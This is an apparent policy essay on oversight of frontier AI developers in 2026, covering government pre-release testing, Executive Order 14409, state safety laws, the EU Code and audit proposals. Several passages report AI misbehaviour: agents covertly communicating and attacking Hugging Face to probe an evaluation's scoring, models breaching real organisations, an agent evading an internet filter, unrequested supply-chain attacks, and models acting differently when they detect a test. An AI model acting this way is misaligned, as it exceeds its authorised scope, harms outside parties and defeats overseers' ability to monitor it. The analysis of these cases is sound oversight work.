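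Testers check the safeguards by trying to make the version meant for the public do what it should refuse. If they fail, this is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold, because one of several million users may get around a filter in a week even if a small team couldn't in a month.

If the results are bad, the developer can strengthen a filter, restrict access or delay the release, and government agencies can prepare their own defences. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to stop a release. An unfavourable result therefore has less legal force than the FDA's refusal to clear a medical device, though a developer would find it awkward to ignore.

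### Who does the testing

The main American testing body is a center at NIST that the Biden administration set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that five large developers now take part, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have worked with CAISI since 2024 and have renegotiated their terms. CAISI tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It can bring in specialists from other agencies, work in classified facilities and assess models again after release.

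By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is roughly 20 a year, counting from the first agreements in 2024. The total doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

CAISI's position has weakened since then. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement left after a few months. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

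The secrecy makes these fears hard to check. The Associated Press contrasts CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Car buyers can use that data to compare models, but a hospital choosing an AI model can't see what CAISI found.

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government also founded in 2023, tests frontier models for similar dangers and likewise depends on voluntary access from developers. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. A large budget pays for experts whom AI companies would otherwise hire and for the computing time that hundreds of attempts require, though it doesn't guarantee good tests.

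### The text of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skills had led the company to restrict access in April, had prompted the order. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a review of frontier models. It has four main elements:

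- **A classified benchmark.** The departments must develop a secret process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold.
- **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
- **Early access.** Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.
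- **No licensing.** Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing an AI model.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and the public release may follow much later. If Anthropic had used this process for Mythos Preview, the government would have had the model up to 30 days before the companies in Project Glasswing. It is unclear from the text how the period would work for a developer that planned to release a model to everyone at once.

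The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone grow a dangerous virus but was bad at hacking would not reach the threshold, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also sets no level of danger at which a developer must change or withhold a model. Designation gives the government early access and a say in who else gets it, but nothing in the order's text would stop a participating developer from releasing the model on day 31, whatever the testers had found.

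The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could miss dangerous models if large developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that the government's systems would hold sensitive details about models and security flaws, making those systems attractive to attackers. Testers with access to such details need security at least as good as the developer's.

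### A framework the public can't read

The departments finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then previewed it to selected technology companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the administration to publish it, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

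The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and who has seen it. A week earlier, two Democratic senators had asked the administration how much industry had influenced it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

Some of the framework's contents may have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework exempts open-source models and limits use of a model by the developer's employees during a 30-day review. This second-hand account may be incomplete. If the exemption exists, the framework does not cover open-source models, which are the hardest to withdraw.

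The administration has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and some questions may reveal how to attack real systems. But it could publish other parts of the framework without disclosing the questions, including how long a review takes, how a developer may challenge a designation and which updates need another review. Until it does, the selected companies have an advantage because they can plan their releases around rules that their smaller competitors haven't read.

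### Is the scheme voluntary in practice?

Adam Conner, who also wrote the article in Lawfare, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now controls who may use a new frontier model and when. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also describes a de facto licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Both rely on what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in the weeks after Trump signed the order:

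| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone | OpenAI has not yet released it |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | OpenAI releases it to a small group of partners at the government's request |
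| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its order, and Fable 5 returns the next day | Access remains limited |
| 8 July | Fable 5 is available | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch |

Anthropic's case began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain. Its order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees and reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users.

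Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration turned to export controls only after officials spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Both accounts could be true. Officials with a few hours to judge a new weakness may reasonably act before they know whether rival models share it. But the administration had published no criteria for doing so, and the public still can't tell whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

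OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Conner considers that order an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's managers very likely took it into account.

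Conner and ARI are therefore right that the government held back access to models in at least two cases. Their term "licensing" fits less well, because a licensing system applies the same rule to every developer. The government ordered one company to restrict models it had already released and asked another to delay most of a launch. Both cases predate the finished framework, so they don't show how it works. A better test would be whether a developer could decline a review and release its model without reprisal.

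Conner also calls the Commerce Department's action a stark contradiction of the no-licensing clause, which seems too strong as a legal claim. The clause prevents anyone from reading section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't stop officials from using powers they already have under export law. That distinction would do little to reassure a developer deciding whether to refuse a review.

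The administration describes its general approach as the opposite of licensing. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation and prefers what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing", including a voluntary accord that large developers signed in September. Some of the president's allies thought the June actions departed from this approach. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access put the country's pro-innovation strategy at risk.

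Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let courts review the decision. With a public rule, developers would know what could stop a release, and officials could act against a dangerous model without stretching a law meant for exports.

### Which updates would need a new test

A developer can change a model substantially after testers have finished. Executive Order 14409 has no rule on when a changed model must be tested again. It refers to models under development and to new models, but doesn't specify whether an updated version counts as new. The unpublished framework may settle this, but developers who haven't seen it can't plan for it. The CAISI agreements allow assessment after release, though the announcement doesn't list which changes would lead to one.

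The tests that a change calls for depend on what it could affect:

| Change | Possible effect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| More training | The model may gain skills or refuse less often | Capabilities and safeguards |
| New tools, such as the ability to run programs | The model may carry out an attack that it could previously only describe | Capabilities, with the tools connected |
| New system instructions | The model may agree to requests it used to refuse | Safeguards |
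| A weaker or missing filter | More dangerous requests may get through | Safeguards |
| More computing time for each answer | The model may solve harder problems | Capabilities, with the extra time |

Testing a model without its safeguards helps if the developer later removes a filter, because the testers already know what the model can do without it and only have to reconsider who should have access. New tools are harder to handle because customers can connect their own, so the developer and the government may not know which combinations are in use.

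Fable 5 is one example of testing after a change. Before the model returned, Anthropic added a new safety filter, which the Commerce Department's AI lab tested, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Anthropic also agreed to coordinate future launches with the government. But the government negotiated these terms privately with one company after an emergency, and another developer that weakened a filter would not know from them whether it had to tell anyone.

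Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in Congress on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and again before deploying them with "substantial modifications". The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

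Much would depend on what counts as "substantial". If five developers each updated one model every two weeks, they would produce 130 versions a year, more than six times the number of evaluations CAISI has averaged. At 30 days per review, each developer would have about two versions waiting at any time, and at 60 days about four. If only one update in ten counted as substantial, the government would have 13 to examine, which looks manageable. But developers would decide that the other 117 were minor, and they would have the same reason as a carmaker to classify doubtful cases as minor.

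A measurable trigger would give developers less discretion over when to return for review. Suppose a developer ran 200 hacking tasks on each new version and had to return for a full review if the success rate rose by ten percentage points. A smaller margin would cause many false alarms, because two runs of the same version could differ by nine points by chance if the model solves 30% of the tasks. As under the FDA's rules for devices, the developer would have to compare each version with the last one the government had reviewed. If each update added three points, the fourth would trigger a review.

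A developer can't run the benchmark's classified tasks on its own computers every two weeks, but it could use public tasks for routine checks and let the government run the classified ones on a random sample of updates. A developer that had trained its model to do well on the public tasks would then risk being caught.

### How this differs from medical-device review

The FDA usually judges a device for a stated purpose. It can check whether a program detects collapsed lungs accurately enough, or whether the program is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to be judged for, and there is no settled standard for how much help with hacking or biology is too much.

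Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 resembles a claim of substantial equivalence, since the company argued that other available models had the same capability. The argument has some merit, because withdrawing one of several equally capable models protects few people. But if each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than those already available, the accepted level of danger will rise with each release. FDA can ask for clinical data when a new device raises different safety questions, but AI testers have no agreed limit to apply.

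Anthropic has since proposed its own limit in a draft bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through specified dangers such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI* objects that none of the recent incidents with AI agents caused harm on that scale, so the law would have almost no effect. That objection is only partly fair, because the limit applies to harm a model might cause, and a near miss could reveal such a risk. But predicting whether a model will cause $1 billion in damage is much harder than measuring how many tumours a program misses.

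AI testers also have less time. FDA aims to decide on a moderate-risk device within 90 days, and the maker has usually collected the evidence beforehand. The government's testers get up to 30 days with a covered model and may have to produce much of the evidence themselves. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would help by requiring developers to share information about training and their own safety tests. But it would also let a developer deploy its model if the government missed the deadline, so a model could be released because an understaffed testing centre fell behind. A device maker that needs clearance must wait for FDA's decision, however late it is.

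FDA publishes guidance on what it expects, so a small device maker can find out before starting a study. An AI developer can ask the government whether its model is a covered frontier model, but lawyers at Paul Weiss note that the benchmarks used to decide may never become public. If a mistake in the test led the NSA director to designate a model, the developer might have trouble finding the mistake.

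A model may behave differently when it detects a test. An ordinary X-ray program gives the same answer for the same image whether or not it is being tested. But in 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and to control pollution fully only during them. An AI model could learn to do something similar without any engineer intending it. Test scenarios often look artificial, and researchers have seen models write in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. A model that recognises a test might refuse harmful requests more carefully than it would with customers, or do worse at hacking than it could.

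Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by copying the files and messages of a real company. They can also compare how the model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary use after release, but only if the developer gives them records of that use.

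## Oversight of frontier AI developers as organisations

Government testers usually see a frontier AI model shortly before its release, when the developer's staff may already have used it for months. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want rules that apply to the developer itself and cover its work from training onwards. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that partly follow this approach, and six large technology companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House on their internal controls.

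### The case for regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Under entity-based regulation, the rules apply to a company because of its own characteristics, such as how much it spends on research.

Lawmakers have more often based rules on the model than on the developer. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a later amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill. Its supporters had defended the 10²⁶ threshold as a rough way to capture the next generation of models, since no research had found that models become dangerous at that point.

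Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often need such proxies, but they argue that training compute (the number of calculations used in training) is becoming a worse one. Their main example is OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason, so its abilities also depend on computing power used after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

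Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to have an older model write practice problems for it. The law applies only if the calculations for the practice problems count, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. Similar questions arise when a training run crashes and restarts, or when a model keeps learning while in use. Two states might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

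A threshold for single models can also miss the risk from several models used together. A hundred small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, though none would reach the threshold alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable AI agent, which can carry out tasks by itself but lacks dangerous biological data. The other is weaker but has the data. Each might look acceptable in a test, but together they could pose a serious risk.

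Testing a finished model would not reveal some dangers, because they arise before release or have little to do with the model's abilities. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets or to build its successors. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

Lawmakers could instead write a rule that applies once a model shows a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such properties. If developers stopped looking, the loss would be serious, because the public currently depends on them for much of what it knows about frontier models.

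Some writers compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as organisations. A failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous, whereas a drug seldom becomes riskier because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory. A model on a developer's own servers is more like a bank's product than a drug, since the developer keeps changing and guarding it. The comparison is weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer's later conduct makes little difference to copies it doesn't control.

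### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or that plans to spend more than that in the current year.

A company that spent $600 million last year and plans to spend $1.2 billion this year would therefore be covered before it had finished training any model. One that spent $1.1 billion last year and plans to spend $300 million this year would stay covered until the end of the year. A company might try to avoid coverage by splitting $1.2 billion in spending between two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

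Once the law covers a company, regulators no longer need to define what counts as a new model, rather than an update or a new combination of old models. The company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or using. Between those reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or substantially increase the risk of severe harm.

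This avoids a dispute over wording, but the company still has to judge which of its decisions are major. If it ships 26 updates a year and reports two, a regulator has to work out whether the other 24 were minor, as it would with a carmaker that classifies its own updates. The periodic reports help because they cover the effects of all 26 updates.

A fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, $1 billion would buy eight times as much training after three years, and increasingly capable developers would fall below the threshold. A fixed compute threshold has the opposite problem, because cheaper computing brings a growing number of ordinary models above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer revisions because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. That seems likely, and legislators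 can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

### Objections to entity-based rules

A well-run company can still release a dangerous model, and the FDA's pilot ran into the same problem with medical software. The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra found behaviour that an appraisal of OpenAI could not have revealed. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack against targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

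Ball and Ramakrishnan don't address this objection directly, but their proposal allows a reply. Spending would determine which companies the law covers, and the law could still require those companies to have each model tested. The objection therefore weakens the case for using an appraisal instead of product tests, but has little effect on the case for choosing companies by their size.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it more worrying that small developers would escape the rule. Models well behind the frontier may eventually be able to help someone make a biological weapon. A company that spends $200 million could then publish the weights of such a model without being covered by a rule that starts at $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the frontier would still need its own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They favour making critical infrastructure harder to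 attack. They argue that strict limits on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

Large incumbents may also gain from rules built around them. A high threshold partly addresses this concern by sparing start-ups the cost of compliance. But regulators would learn what good practice looks like from the few companies they supervise, so a start-up that later crossed the threshold would have to meet standards that suit its largest rivals. The participants in the FDA's pilot had a similar advantage. A regulator could reduce this advantage by consulting smaller companies on the standards and giving newly covered ones time to adapt.

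### What the state laws and the EU Code require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

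All three laws combine a test of the model with a test of the company. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. A frontier developer that had raised $3 billion from investors but sold nothing would have to publish some basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it fully.

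A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company looks for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, protects model weights from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer also sends the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. California and Illinois require developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers to the company, and forbid retaliation against staff who report them to the authorities.

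For each new or substantially modified model, a large developer publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish the report on the day of release, and it does not need any of the three states to approve the report or the model first.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's binding rules for general-purpose AI, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to adopt a framework before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They also send a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the Commission, before placing it on the market (BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

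| Rules | Safety framework | Report per model | What counts as a new or modified model | Outside audit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers publish, follow and yearly review one | Developers publish it by the day of release | Large developers describe how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers publish, follow and yearly review one, and must describe it "in detail" | Developers publish it by the day of release | Large developers describe how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
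| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large developers publish, follow and yearly review one from January 2028 | Developers publish it by the day of release, with risk summaries that computers can read | Large developers describe how they decide that a model is "substantially modified" | Every year from January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories adopt one before release and keep it up to date | The AI Office receives it before the model goes on the market | Significant changes to the model or its environment call for an updated framework | Independent evaluators test the model, with two exemptions | None for breaking the Code, but the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

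The state laws let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but they require it to publish its method for deciding, so outsiders can compare the method with what the company later does. For example, a developer might define a model in its framework as substantially modified once its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rises by ten percentage points. If the developer writes only that senior staff will use their judgement, outsiders have no standard to check its decisions against.

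The laws also don't set a level of safety that developers must meet. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. A developer could publish and follow a weak framework without breaking any rule. It could also weaken a strict framework, provided it published the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The states' penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine would be 0.005% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. Bad publicity may worry the developer more than a state fine, but only if outsiders learn of the violation.

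The Illinois audit should make violations easier to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the California and New York laws have no similar requirement. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main duties, explains any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the delay until 2028 gives developers time to fit the new duties into any programmes they already have for the other two states.

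Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who might hope to be hired again next year. Illinois could assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, without changing what the auditors examine.

The EU Code is stricter in one respect, since it calls for outside evaluation of the model itself. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions, one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to a model already shown to comply. The second exemption saves repeated work on minor variants, but it carries the same risk of gradual drift as a claim of substantial equivalence.

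### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

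The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December to agree on dates, as CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the Accord.

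The auditors could therefore start a month before the standards are due. This would be useful if they help make the standards measurable, but an auditor who helps write a standard may later be reluctant to call it inadequate. The announced dates also do not settle what an auditor must examine or whether the public will see the findings.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the Accord. California law may give the Accord some indirect force, because it punishes frontier developers for materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have met the standards might break that law, but openly abandoning the standards would not.

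### Failures and restraint in 2026

The clearest argument for overseeing more than releases came from an evaluation at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible (OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

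METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

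A review at release would have come too late, because the harm happened during testing. Executive Order 14409 gives government testers early access to a model but doesn't make them responsible for how the developer isolates its own experiments. An inspector who examined OpenAI's test environment might have noticed that agents could reach one another and the internet, though it is uncertain whether an ordinary appraisal would have gone into that much detail.

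Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). California's law already required large developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use, but the breaches show that publishing a description of controls doesn't ensure that they work.

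California law might not have required a report of the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and its other categories mostly require serious harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' message board meets that description. A regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe would want to hear about such an incident either way, and a lower threshold for reporting near misses would make clear that developers must report it.

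OpenAI changed its behaviour after the attack. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In September, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

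OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product after its own tests found a problem is evidence in favour of process review. No regulator is known to have ordered it. Giving up a release costs money, so it is stronger evidence of a company's priorities than a written promise. But OpenAI acted after months of public criticism, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have done the same without that criticism.

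OpenAI's fixes were also incomplete. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to a Press Trust of India report that month. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The company reacted faster than in July, but its new controls had failed to keep the agent offline.

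Developers have also loosened their own safety frameworks. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

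A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a careful company that pauses alone may leave the lead to a less careful one. But they make a company's safeguards depend partly on its competitors, whom its auditor can't inspect. An appraisal also becomes outdated quickly. One that credited Anthropic in January for its promise to pause would have been wrong by March. A regulator that relies on a framework should therefore repeat the relevant part of its appraisal whenever the developer changes the text.

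### What an appraisal of an AI developer would measure

An appraiser could start by checking whether a developer repeats its tests after each change. If a developer ships 26 updates a year and each requires four sets of tests, it should run 104 sets. If it ran 96, it completed 92%. The appraiser would also need to know which eight it skipped, because eight missing hacking tests would be far more worrying than eight missing translation tests. Computer logs make the completion rate one of the easier measures to check, but a perfect score would show only that the developer ran the tests it had chosen. The GPT-4o update, for example, passed its checks because none of them measured flattery.

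The time from a warning to a rollback would show how quickly a developer acts. An internal incident may leave no earlier version to restore, so the appraiser should instead measure the time until the dangerous activity stops. It helps to measure the time taken to notice a problem separately from the time taken to act on it. OpenAI discovered its own role in the Hugging Face attack nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

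A developer can understate its response time by measuring from too late a point. If staff ignore an alarm for a week and then act within an hour of reading it, the developer might report a response time of one hour. Response time should run from the earliest warning in the logs, even if nobody read it at the time, so Knight Capital's 97 unread emails would count as a warning.

Incidents per deployment, a familiar measure for ordinary software, suits AI agents badly. A developer with one incident among 26 releases and three more during internal tests would report a rate of 3.8%, leaving out three of its four incidents. A better denominator would be the hours agents spend working, both inside and outside the company. Someone would still have to decide whether to count an attack by 700 agents as one incident or 700.

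A developer that watches its agents closely will record more incidents than one that doesn't, so the appraiser could ask what share of incidents the company found before outsiders did. If a company detected 18 of 20 incidents itself, its monitoring is probably working, even though 20 looks like a lot. This measure would count against OpenAI in July, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents.

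Finally, an appraiser could look at decisions in which safety staff prevailed. Suppose they objected to ten releases in a year and managers delayed or changed six. That 60% rate is hard to interpret without reading the cases, because safety staff who object only when they expect to win will have a high rate, and managers can lower the number of recorded objections by settling disputes by phone. The most informative cases are those in which a delay was expensive. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra might be one, if an appraiser could see who argued for and against the release.

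How the company works may change between appraisals. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. If they are roughly right, an auditor who visited in February and returned a year later would find people supervising a lot of work that they used to direct. The auditor would need to ask how many of Claude's decisions a person reviews, and how often that person changes one.

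### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a range of possible duties without endorsing a particular set. The lightest would only require developers to disclose their riskiest activities, while the strictest would have the government inspect them as closely as it inspects nuclear power plants. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors for decisions that its own rules classify as especially risky. The auditors would be present before a decision is final, but a company could avoid them by classifying fewer decisions as especially risky.

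ARI's 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, distinguishes compliance, meaning whether a developer follows its safety framework, from adequacy, meaning whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. Illinois' audit mainly covers compliance. Under ARI's plan, the federal standards could change as safety research advances, but could not reduce the margin of safety. The government would always judge adequacy itself, because that judgement also determines what the next standards should be.

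ARI wants both tests of models and inspections of companies. Tests can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and inspections can show that the developer never ran a test it had promised. The inspectors would work like the permanent teams the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest American banks. Developers would also file quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and report material changes within four business days.

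The government would at first carry out every examination, because ARI sees no healthy market of independent verifiers yet. Once accredited verifiers exist, a developer would choose one for each area of risk, and the government would examine the same area separately. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would still do a share of the examinations in every area so that its staff kept their skills. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests this precaution is sensible.

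ARI expects the government to run short of time before it runs short of expertise, which seems optimistic. With six developers and ARI's five areas of risk, each cycle would involve 30 examinations of compliance and another 30 of adequacy, a lot of work for the government's small testing centre. ARI does ask for dedicated funding and special hiring powers, and without them its first phase would probably not be carried out in practice.

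In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that third-party evaluators work inside the developers, and he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is present during training could notice a problem like the one at Hugging Face months before an annual auditor would. But Boeing's representatives also worked inside the company and still came under pressure, so embedded evaluators would need a separate employer and a way to report directly to the regulator.

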